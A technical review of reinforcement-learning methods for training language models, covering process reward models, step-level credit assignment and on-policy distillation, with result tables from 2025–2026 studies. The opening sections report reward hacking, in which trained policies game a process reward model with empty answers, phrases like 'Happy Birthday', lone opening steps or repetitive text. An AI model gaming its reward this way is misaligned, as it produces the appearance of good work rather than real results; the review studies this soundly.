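To find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues used another model to rephrase the trained policy's solutions to unseen problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The policy had averaged 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed low.

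This was a hard test for any reward because the policy was small and solved almost none of the problems before training. A verifier would also have provided little signal. The experiment shows that a high PRM score can be meaningless, but it doesn't show that a verifier would have done better on these problems.

Gadetsky and colleagues' May 2026 study used problems that the policies could often solve, and repeated each run with three random seeds. With the human-labelled PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed within 50 updates, even though the team used PURE's minimum rule. Policies trained with this PRM eventually wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which received a reward of about 0.65. Cheng and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in their runs, including answers that consisted only of "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". They explain that a PRM processes text from left to right, so its score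 for a step can't take into account that nothing follows.

The unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit. Both Qwen2.5-Math policies completed all 532 updates with no sign of reward hacking, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B collapsed in a different way after about 100 updates. It wrote one correct opening step, such as splitting an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and stopped. These fragments scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

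To find the cause, the team trained a third PRM with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The empty answers disappeared, and the policy instead learned to put a whole solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to determine which shortcut a policy finds. It is still unclear why human labels led to the worst shortcut.

Reward hacking also depends on other training settings. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a different PRM built from the same human labels, and training collapsed only after 270 updates. They used half the learning rate for runs without a verifier, which may explain part of the delay.

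### Step scores with a final-answer check

The best results come from combining a process reward model (PRM) with a verifier. Cheng and colleagues trained with step scores on about 8,000 problems and also checked the final answer on a tenth of them. Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same combination with their PRMs.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) gives the verifier priority. If the rollouts on a problem include both successes and failures, the method is ordinary GRPO. If all of them fail, the PRM scores the steps, and each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the group average. Before training, all rollouts failed on 46% of the problems in the MATH dataset for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and on 83% in a harder dataset.

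The table shows average accuracy for the three methods, with the unsupervised PRM in the middle rows. Each study used its own benchmarks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Study and policy | Verifier only | PRM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
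| Gadetsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6% | 48.2% |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.8% | 10.0% | 27.8% |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.0% | 40.9% | 43.6% |

The combination beat the verifier alone in all eight rows, by 0.5 to 5 points. This is encouraging, but several of the gains are less reliable than they look. Of the 5 points that Cheng and colleagues gained with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 come from solving nine more problems in one 40-problem contest. The gains on their other two policies are spread more evenly.

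Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative changes. In the 7-billion-parameter case, solving one more AIME problem counts as a 50% improvement. Average accuracy rose by only 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. With the smaller policy, Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes how GRPO normalises its updates and needs no PRM, reached 26.6%, so using a PRM gave an advantage of 1.2 percentage points over the best method without one.

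Some of the PRM-only results depend on stopping training at the right time. Cheng and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, and for Qwen2.5-7B, Gadetsky and colleagues used the last checkpoint before reward hacking. To know when to stop, a developer would need some outside check, such as accuracy on problems with known answers.

The studies found different levels of protection from a verifier. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, checking a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable. In Gadetsky and colleagues' runs, every policy trained on the human-labelled PRM collapsed even with these checks, and one collapsed earlier with them than without. With a partial check, the PRM still determines the reward for most problems, so a policy can still exploit the PRM's flaws.

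The verifier can also reward bad text. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, training was stable for 360 updates. Then the verifier rewarded some long, highly repetitive answers that ended in the right result, and within five updates the policy had collapsed into repetition.

Under VeriGate's stricter rule, the PRM doesn't determine the rewards when the verifier can distinguish good attempts from bad. Without this restriction, the same step rewards lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy to 21.7%, below ordinary GRPO's. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy can't gain by raising all scores on a problem by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover padding, which adds steps to one rollout and so raises the sums only for its early steps.

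Outside mathematics, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyse data. With step rewards, the agents scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, higher than with outcome rewards alone. The outcome-only run stopped improving after about 200 updates, while the run with step rewards kept improving.

### PRMs that reason before they score

A PRM usually reads a solution once and outputs numbers. Newer PRMs first write an analysis of the reasoning, which might help them detect an empty answer or a missing calculation. Xiong and colleagues trained one of these with GRPO, rewarding it when its assessment of a step matched the label from sampled continuations. It found faulty steps more reliably than PRMs trained by ordinary fine-tuning. They also used it to select better training data for the policy, which is safer than using it to reward each step because the policy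 can't adapt to the PRM's mistakes during the run.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge without step labels. The judge writes an analysis, labels every step and predicts whether the final answer is correct, but its reward depends only on that prediction. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,200 solutions performed strongly on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, had found explicit step labels critical.

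Better error detection doesn't necessarily make a PRM a better reward. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM detects errors less well than the best supervised PRMs on ProcessBench, but it improved all three policies trained with it.

### Equal updates and equal compute

None of these studies compares step and outcome rewards at equal total compute. Cheng and colleagues come closest. They report that runs with a PRM matched the MATH-500 accuracy of the run with a verifier alone after about 30% as many updates.

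Most of that saving would probably remain after counting the compute used for scoring. Reading a finished rollout takes about a third of the arithmetic needed to train on it. If generating rollouts takes 5 to 14 times as much compute as training, as Lambert estimates for Olmo 3, a PRM of the same size as the policy adds only about 2–6% to the compute for each update. A PRM that writes an analysis of every step uses far more. Ten analyses of 500 tokens each add 5,000 tokens per rollout, which could double the compute needed for generation.

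Building the PRM takes extra resources. Gadetsky and colleagues trained theirs in about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, which is modest, and the same PRM can be used in many runs. But PRM800K required 800,000 human judgements, and labels from continuations require many additional rollouts. If developers have to retrain the PRM repeatedly as the policy learns to exploit it, as the DeepSeek-R1 team feared, the efficiency gains could disappear.

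So step rewards have beaten outcome rewards at an equal number of updates, and plausibly at equal compute when a suitable PRM already exists. The evidence covers policies with up to 7 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics problems similar to those the PRM was trained on. Part of the gain may be a form of distillation from a larger model. Gadetsky and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter PRM helped the smallest policy most, and VeriGate's 7-billion-parameter PRM also helped the smaller policy more, but Cheng and colleagues' results don't follow this pattern.

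There is little evidence that step rewards help on the hardest problems, where theory gives them the greatest advantage. Agrawal and colleagues trained on problems where all rollouts still failed after a full pass of GRPO through the training data. The verifier's reward stayed close to zero whether they used GRPO, PRM scores alone or VeriGate. PRMs were also less accurate on harder problems, where they gave low scores to many correct solutions. A PRM that has learned from easier problems may therefore be least reliable where the verifier provides no signal.

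## Training trials that trace the final reward back to single steps

Another family of methods checks only the final answer and estimates how much each step contributed to the result. This avoids adding a process reward model, which the policy could exploit. The best evidence comes from long tasks with tools, where one method beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points using the same number of rollouts. In mathematics, the gains over GRPO are smaller or depend on extra computation that GRPO did not get.

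### The step advantage

Suppose a model is partway through a problem and would reach the right answer in 60% of its continuations. It then divides both sides of an equation by a quantity that could be zero, after which it succeeds only 20% of the time. The *step advantage* is the resulting change in success probability, $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$. Training should make this step less likely, even when the model recovers and gives the right answer.

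GRPO arrives at the same number on average, but with a lot of noise. Assume that the success rate from the start of the problem is also 60%, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. A rollout with the bad step then gets +0.4 if it succeeds and −0.6 if it fails, for an average of

$$0.2 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = -0.4.$$

The standard deviation around that average is also 0.4, and one in five such rollouts reinforces the bad step. A developer can reduce the noise by estimating the step advantage more precisely or by averaging over more rollouts. Which is better depends on how much compute the estimate takes.

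### Value networks and fresh continuations

PPO estimates success probabilities with a value network trained alongside the policy. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared the network's predictions with reliable success rates, which they obtained by sampling 256 continuations from intermediate points in solutions.

For a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, the share of the value network's predictions within 0.05 of the true rate started low and rose to only 65%. When the team sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network identified the best one at close to chance level for most of training. It still scored well on a standard measure of overall fit, but a network can do that by recognising which problems are easy, without being able to tell a good step from a bad one. This weakness at judging steps may explain why GRPO loses so little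 by doing without a value network.

VinePPO replaces the network with sampling. It generates nine new continuations from the start of each step and counts how many succeed. In the example above, this cuts the standard deviation from 0.4 to about 0.21.

Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute, since for a ten-step solution they add up to the length of about 50 full rollouts. The measured slowdown was smaller than that, partly because the software generates many continuations in parallel. With the 7-billion-parameter model, an update took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, and with a 1.1-billion-parameter model it took 380 seconds, compared with 80.

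VinePPO made up for this by needing fewer updates. On the same hardware, it brought the larger model to PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that the smaller model needed a third of the time, although the average update times suggest about half. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy, which is useful when hard problems with checkable answers are scarce.

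### Segments and trees

*Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) notes that the compute needed for sampling grows with the number of points at which a method estimates success. A method can save compute by estimating success only at the ends of longer segments or by also training on the continuations, and *tree sampling* does both.

Suppose the model writes two versions of the first third of a solution, continues each in two ways, and finishes each of those in two ways. This produces eight rollouts from 14 segments, whereas eight separate rollouts would need 24. The success rate at a branching point is the share of correct endings among those that follow it. If three of the four endings after an opening are correct, but only one of the two after a particular second segment, that segment gets a score of $0.50 - 0.75 = -0.25$. The eight rollouts are less varied than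 separate ones would be, because they share only two openings.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that GRPO already does something similar. When several rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens, their updates to those tokens add up, so the shared opening in effect gets their average reward. The paper finds such overlaps are very common in practice. Tree sampling makes the shared openings longer.

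Branching also changes which rollouts the model trains on, so a fair test has to separate that effect from the effect of finer credit. *ForkGRPO* (2026) separates the two in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes rather than strictly from left to right. Each variant started from the same checkpoint and trained for ten more updates with each of five random seeds.

| Sampling | Credit | GSM8K accuracy |
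|---|---|---|
| Separate rollouts | Whole rollout | 88.8% ± 0.5 |
| Branching | Whole rollout | 89.7% ± 0.2 |
| Branching | Segment | 89.5% ± 0.3 |
| Branching | Both | 90.3% ± 0.1 |

Branching alone accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 points gained. Segment credit helped only when combined with credit for the whole rollout. The effects are small, and ten updates are too few to show whether they last.

### Weighting tokens without new samples

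The methods that use the least compute generate no extra text and only change how the reward is spread over existing tokens. Many give more weight to high-entropy tokens, where the model is unsure what comes next. Most tokens finish a word or copy a formula, so the model is almost certain of them. When two continuations are equally likely, the model may be choosing between two approaches, but it may also be choosing between "so" and "therefore", which has no effect on the answer.

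*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a trial of this idea with agents. CARL, a 2025 method, updated the model only on high-entropy actions and matched training on all actions with 72% fewer gradient updates. The saving in total compute is probably much smaller, because the model still has to generate every rollout. It would be only 5–12% based on Lambert's figures for Olmo 3.

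*GRPO-λ* (2025) spreads the final reward unevenly over the tokens, also without a value network. In one set of four comparisons with GRPO, the variant that favours recent tokens raised the average mathematics score by 5 to 10 points in three cases and made almost no difference in the fourth. A second variant raised the score in two cases and lowered it in two. The gains came only where GRPO scored below 15%, so they may partly reflect GRPO runs that had gone badly.

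Reweighting tokens can also improve accuracy just by changing the size of the updates, even if the weights don't pick out the important tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares its method with a control that gives every token a random weight between 0 and 1. Without such a control, better accuracy doesn't show that a method has found the important tokens.

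### Finding and replacing the first error

All of these methods depend on some attempts succeeding. *InT* (intervention training), by Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), addresses this dependence by having the model correct its own failed solutions.

The team collected about 4,500 mathematics problems that the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had failed to solve in 64 or more attempts, or that had passed a similar filter. For each problem, they gave the model one of its failed rollouts and a reference solution. The model checked the rollout step by step, identified the first error, and wrote a single replacement step, usually under 200 tokens long. The team discarded replacements that revealed the final answer. The model then continued from the corrected step without the reference solution.

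The table shows the results on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts.

| Text the model continued from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| The same steps and the original error | 0.07% | 29 |
| The same steps and a correction written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| The same steps and a correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

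The original error has a step advantage of almost zero because the model was already very unlikely to succeed, so measuring the model's own steps would not have identified the error. The correction raises the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points, mostly thanks to the reference solution. InT therefore assigns credit and also gives the model information that the final reward doesn't contain.

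The success rates and the problem counts don't quite agree. With the 32 continuations per problem that the paper reports, 29 solved problems would mean a success rate of at least 0.27%. The figures would agree with about 128 continuations per problem. The rise from 29 to 80 solved problems is safer evidence than the success rates.

For training, the team kept 1,076 problems on which at least one of 32 continuations from the correction succeeded. They fine-tuned the model on the steps before the error, followed by the correction, and left out everything after it. When they included a successful continuation, the model solved 111 of 235 problems in a separate test, down from 202. The team argues that copying complete solutions leaves the model less room to explore.

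Finally, they trained this model and several alternatives with GRPO for 400 updates. Scores are pass@1 for the first two benchmarks below and pass@8 for the next two. The last column is the average of all four.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| GRPO only | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
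| GRPO with hints from partial solutions | 16.9% | 47.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

InT beat GRPO alone on all four benchmarks, by 3.0 points on average. On IMO-AnswerBench it led by 2.2 points, which is less than one of the test's 40 problems. The gain of nearly 14 points that the paper highlights on that benchmark is measured from the starting model, and GRPO alone gained almost 12 points. The paper's averages show a larger lead over GRPO because they include the score on the training problems.

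Fine-tuning on complete reference solutions did more harm than good. Yang and colleagues note that the starting model would rarely write such text, so learning to imitate it disrupts the model's existing reasoning. An InT example is mostly the model's own words, with one short correction. After fine-tuning on InT examples, and before GRPO, pass@k was higher than the starting model's at every $k$ from 16 to 1,024 on samples of 32 training and 32 test problems. Small corrections can therefore widen coverage when they bring in outside information.

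The comparison gave every method the same number of GRPO updates, but not the same total compute. Selecting the corrections took roughly 130,000 continuations, and InT also needed the fine-tuning stage. The team didn't test a process reward model or VinePPO-style continuations, so it is unclear whether InT is the best use of that compute.

### Comparing steps taken from the same state

An agent that uses tools often returns to the same web page or room, whereas different partial solutions in mathematics never merge. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called GiGPO that uses these repeat visits. GiGPO collects eight rollouts of a task, finds the points where the environment was in the same state, and compares what happened after each action taken from that state.

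GiGPO gives credit to single steps by comparing actions taken from the same state. For example, two rollouts reach the same search page in an online shop. In the first, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In the second, it moves to the next page and never finds the product. GiGPO multiplies the final reward, here 1 for a purchase, by a factor such as 0.95 for each action that follows the step. Opening the right product then gets 0.95, opening the wrong one $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$, and moving to the next page 0. Subtracting the average of these values leaves +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The wrong click gets positive credit because the agent recovered, but less than the right one. GiGPO adds this step credit to the usual advantage for the whole rollout.

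The team trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that can take up to 50 actions, and WebShop, a simulated shop with over 1.1 million products. The table shows success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
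| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

GiGPO used the same number of rollouts as GRPO and added about half a second to each six-minute update. PPO's value network did badly with the smaller model, but PPO slightly outperformed GRPO with the larger one.

These environments suit GiGPO because their states often recur. In one ALFWorld run, more than 65% of the distinct states occurred more than once. On a live website, small changes can keep states from matching, and without any matches GiGPO works like GRPO. Two matching states can also have different histories, so an action that looks good on average may be wrong for a particular rollout.

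*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) introduces a successor method, GACA, which gives more weight to the same-state comparison when the model's response was unusually improbable. This resembles entropy weighting. With GACA, the smaller model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld, almost 11 points above GiGPO's published result.

Much of GACA's lead over GiGPO comes from other changes. GACA trained for up to 300 updates and GiGPO for 150. After 150 updates, GACA had reached 92.2%. A 2026 study quoted in the same paper got 93.3% from GiGPO by using newer software and showing the agent more of its past actions.

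The paper's own controls are more informative because they share one training setup.

| Credit used for each action | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Whole rollout only | 85.9% |
| Same-state comparison only | 84.6% |
| Equal mix of both | 93.1% |
| GACA's varying mix | 96.9% |
| GACA's weights shuffled within each rollout | 88.5% |

Combining the two kinds of credit added about 7 points, and varying the mix added almost 4 more. The second gain is uncertain because GACA's score comes from a single training run, using the checkpoint that scored highest on the same evaluation. GiGPO's scores in this setting had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across training runs.

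It is also unclear why the varying mix would help. In pairs of decisions from the same rollout, the less probable responses came from points where the model's actions varied more. But the team found no clear evidence that the choice of action at those points had more effect on the final result. Improbable responses may therefore not reliably indicate which steps matter most, even if the weighting works.

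### GRPO with more samples

Since GRPO's credit is right on average, more rollouts should offset some of the noise. Larger groups also have more rollouts that begin the same way, and are more likely to include a rare success. VinePPO uses its continuations only to estimate success rates, so it does not directly reinforce a rare correct solution found in one of them.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) tested this reply on a method that assigns credit to each token based on the model's internal computation. Enlarging GRPO's batch from 4×4 to 8×8 raised its average score on a fixed set of tests from 57.5 to 60.2, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to the finer-credit method's 61.7. On problems like those in training, GRPO with the larger batch still finished 5.2 points behind. The researchers ran the larger batch only once.

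In GACA's agent experiments, training with credit for the whole rollout alone reached 85.9% with up to 300 updates, about what GiGPO had achieved in 150. More training can therefore bring crude credit up to the level that finer credit reaches sooner. But with the same longer training, the equal mix was still 7 points ahead.

Only two of the main comparisons come close to matching compute. GiGPO and GRPO used the same number of rollouts and took almost the same time to run, and VinePPO and PPO ran on the same hardware with their running times recorded. The comparison of VinePPO with GRPO gave each method 64 training rollouts per problem but did not count the continuations that VinePPO also generates. A fairer test would give GRPO enough extra rollouts to match VinePPO's computing time.

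Zhang, whose survey covers work up to July 2026, found no systematic study of whether a fixed budget is better used for more rollouts or for finer credit. Zhang conjectures that more rollouts may be better for short reasoning problems, and finer credit for long tasks with many actions. The GiGPO results fit the conjecture about long tasks, but the conjecture about short problems still needs a direct test.

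## Training trials of token-by-token feedback from a teacher model

Credit-assignment methods infer from final results which steps helped. If a more capable model is available, it can score every token directly. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes a rollout, a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This has raised the scores of small models with less compute than reinforcement learning, and several of the largest open models of 2026 use it late in training. However, most of their teachers were trained with outcome rewards, so distillation mainly passes on abilities that reinforcement learning has already produced.

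### Correcting the student's own text

In the older form of distillation, the teacher writes complete solutions and the student learns to predict each token of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) explains that the student then practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. If the student later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, and further errors build up.

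On-policy distillation avoids this by starting from the student's text:

1. The student writes a rollout $y$ for a problem $x$.
2. The teacher reads the rollout and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself, so this takes one pass through the network.
3. An update changes the student, $\pi_S$, to reduce its total distance from the teacher, $\pi_T$:

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

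Researchers call this the *reverse* KL divergence because the student's distribution comes first. A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student sampled and gives it the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which then goes into an ordinary policy-gradient update. In software that already penalises distance from a frozen copy of the model, a developer only has to swap the copy for the teacher.

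Suppose a student has to calculate 2 + 3 × 4 and answers in three tokens, starting with the sum of 2 and 3.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| × 4 | 90% | 92% | +0.02 |
| = 20 | 95% | 97% | +0.02 |

The correction falls almost entirely on the 5, where the student made its mistake. The final 20 is the wrong answer to the problem, but it correctly continues 5 × 4, so the teacher does not penalize it. GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative advantage.

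Scoring only the sampled tokens adds noise. Suppose the student's other option at the start was 2, to which the student gave a probability of 40% and the teacher 97%. That token would have had an advantage of +0.89. The average advantage over both options, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −1.44, which is minus the KL divergence at that position. Comparing the full distributions gives this average directly, but the teacher must then supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

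### What the cost comparisons count

The best-known efficiency figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on text generated by larger Qwen3 models, then compared two ways to continue training it.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Copying teachers' texts | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
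| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation also raised pass@64, but reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a stronger teacher can widen a small model's coverage.

The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to train the teacher. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% on the same test after a four-stage process that included GRPO. For the largest Qwen3 model, reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Training another small model therefore takes a tenth of the GPU-hours only when a good teacher already exists. The saving matters to a company that made six smaller models this way, but it doesn't apply to the first model with a new skill.

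Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, repeated the experiment with its own software. After fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher solutions, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. By extrapolation, fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million solutions to reach 70%. Distillation cuts the estimated compute ninefold if those solutions already exist and thirtyfold if the teacher still has to generate them. The thirtyfold reduction shrinks to about fourfold when the initial fine-tuning, which both routes need, is included.

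A second experiment by Thinking Machines Lab compared learning a skill through reinforcement learning with copying it from a teacher. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, using 50 to 100 times less compute. Training repeatedly on a single mathematics problem for 20 updates was almost enough to match the teacher.

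The team concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a strategy, and that passing the strategy on to another copy of the model takes little compute. The first copy still needs the full reinforcement learning run to find the strategy, so obtaining both models takes 1–2% more compute than that run alone.

### Merging specialists in the large models of 2026

Developers of large models use the method mainly to combine skills. Reinforcement learning on one type of task can worsen performance on another, which the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls the "see-saw" effect. To counter this, they train a separate specialist for each area and then have all of them teach one student, a method called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD). The training software sends each of the student's rollouts to the specialist for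 that type of problem.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the clearest change in training method. The previous model, V3.2, went through a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, which in V4 "was entirely replaced by On-Policy Distillation". DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist model and trained it with GRPO on its own area, then merged more than ten of them into one model. The team compared full distributions over the vocabulary because using only the sampled tokens gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

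Other developers use the step at different points in training. According to *UI-MOPD* (2026), it is the last training step for both MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses it between stages of reinforcement learning to recover forgotten skills. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 as another model trained with it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into one 250-billion-parameter model by training it only to minimize its distance from those teachers.

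Nvidia kept the mixed stage and added distillation after it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that as the number of task types grew, each contributed too few examples per update. The team therefore trained more than ten specialists, distilled them into the model, trained some new specialists from the distilled model, and distilled again.

### MOPD against other ways of combining skills

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the main alternatives, starting each from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The teachers were specialist models in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. In the table, the mathematics and instruction-following scores are each an average of two benchmarks. The last column is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1.

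| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Share of specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Three separate specialists | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 1 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 53.7% | 71.3% | 39.6% | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning, one area after another | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 0.78 |
| Copying the specialists' texts | 57.5% | 87.2% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
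| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 56.7% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning on all areas at once | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| MOPD | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 0.94 |

MOPD came out ahead, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning is small. More than half of that lead comes from a 1.6-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, or eight of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

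The efficiency claim also depends on whether one counts the specialists' training. MOPD came close to the specialists' level with about 25,000 rollouts on instruction following and 30,000 on software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each area. But training the three specialists had already taken about 500,000 rollouts, roughly as many as the whole mixed run. Including those, MOPD used slightly more rollouts than mixed reinforcement learning and produced a slightly better model.

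Its practical advantages may matter more to a large company. Separate teams can train specialists at the same time, each with its own settings, and if one run fails, they only have to restart training for that specialist.

### Where the teachers came from

DeepSeek-V4 no longer uses reinforcement learning to combine skills, but it still uses GRPO with outcome rewards to create them. The same is true of the MOPD experiment. Without outcome rewards, the student would have little to learn from teachers that started from the same model.

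Some teachers learned in other ways. Nvidia fine-tuned its search specialist on example searches and trained its general reasoning specialist partly on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had itself learned from specialists trained with GRPO.

Distillation can also use outcome rewards. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 adds an outcome-based advantage to the teacher's token-level advantage so that a single teacher's ability doesn't limit the student.

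Repeating the cycle also takes more reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from their merged model. The specialists scored 1.03 on the scale in the table, and distilling them raised the student's score from 0.94 to 0.99.

### Solutions the student rarely writes

The teacher gives feedback only on text that the student produces, so it has few chances to show the student an unfamiliar approach. Nvidia's results show how much this matters. The last column gives the share of the gap between student and specialist that two rounds of distillation closed.

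| Benchmark | Before distillation | After two rounds | Specialist | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 88% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0% | 44.4% | 51.0% | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5% | 88.6% | 92.5% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 87.4% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 32% |
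| HLE (expert questions, no tools) | 25.6% | 26.7% | 32.1% | 17% |

The student learned most on tasks with tools and least on self-contained reasoning. Nvidia's explanation is that a tool-using specialist often rates a different action highest among those the student already tries, whereas the reasoning specialist had learned lines of reasoning that the student rarely starts.

The reverse KL divergence makes such gaps slow to close. A model computes its probabilities from a score for each token, and the update pushes the score of token $v$ up by an amount proportional to

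$$\pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)\right].$$

Suppose a solution depends on a token that the student gives a probability of 0.1% and the teacher 90%, and the two models agree on the relative odds of all other tokens. The KL divergence is then 2.29, and the push is $0.001 \times (6.80 + 2.29) \approx 0.009$. If the student instead learns by copying the teacher's text, the average push is $\pi_T(v) - \pi_S(v) \approx 0.9$, about a hundred times stronger.

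This is why developers often train the student to copy some of the teacher's texts first. In one *Nemotron 3 Ultra* experiment, a brief warm-up of this kind raised the score after distillation from 33.0% to 44.4% on BrowseComp, but only from 26.3% to 26.7% on HLE. A brief warm-up can apparently teach a student a way of working, but not much new reasoning.

### Why a stronger teacher can do worse

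Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and better model, as the teacher. The student's average on the two mathematics tests fell to 48.6%, slightly below its score before any distillation. The average fell below 1% with a version of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The specialist had started from the same model as the student, and its initial distance from the student was only 0.04 per token, compared with 0.19 for the larger model.

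The choice of loss may also depend on this distance. The sampled-token and 64-token versions gave similar results with the specialists as teachers. DeepSeek prefers to use the full distribution, but Nvidia found that full distributions did worse on some tasks with tools, perhaps because a teacher's probabilities become unreliable on text it would never write.

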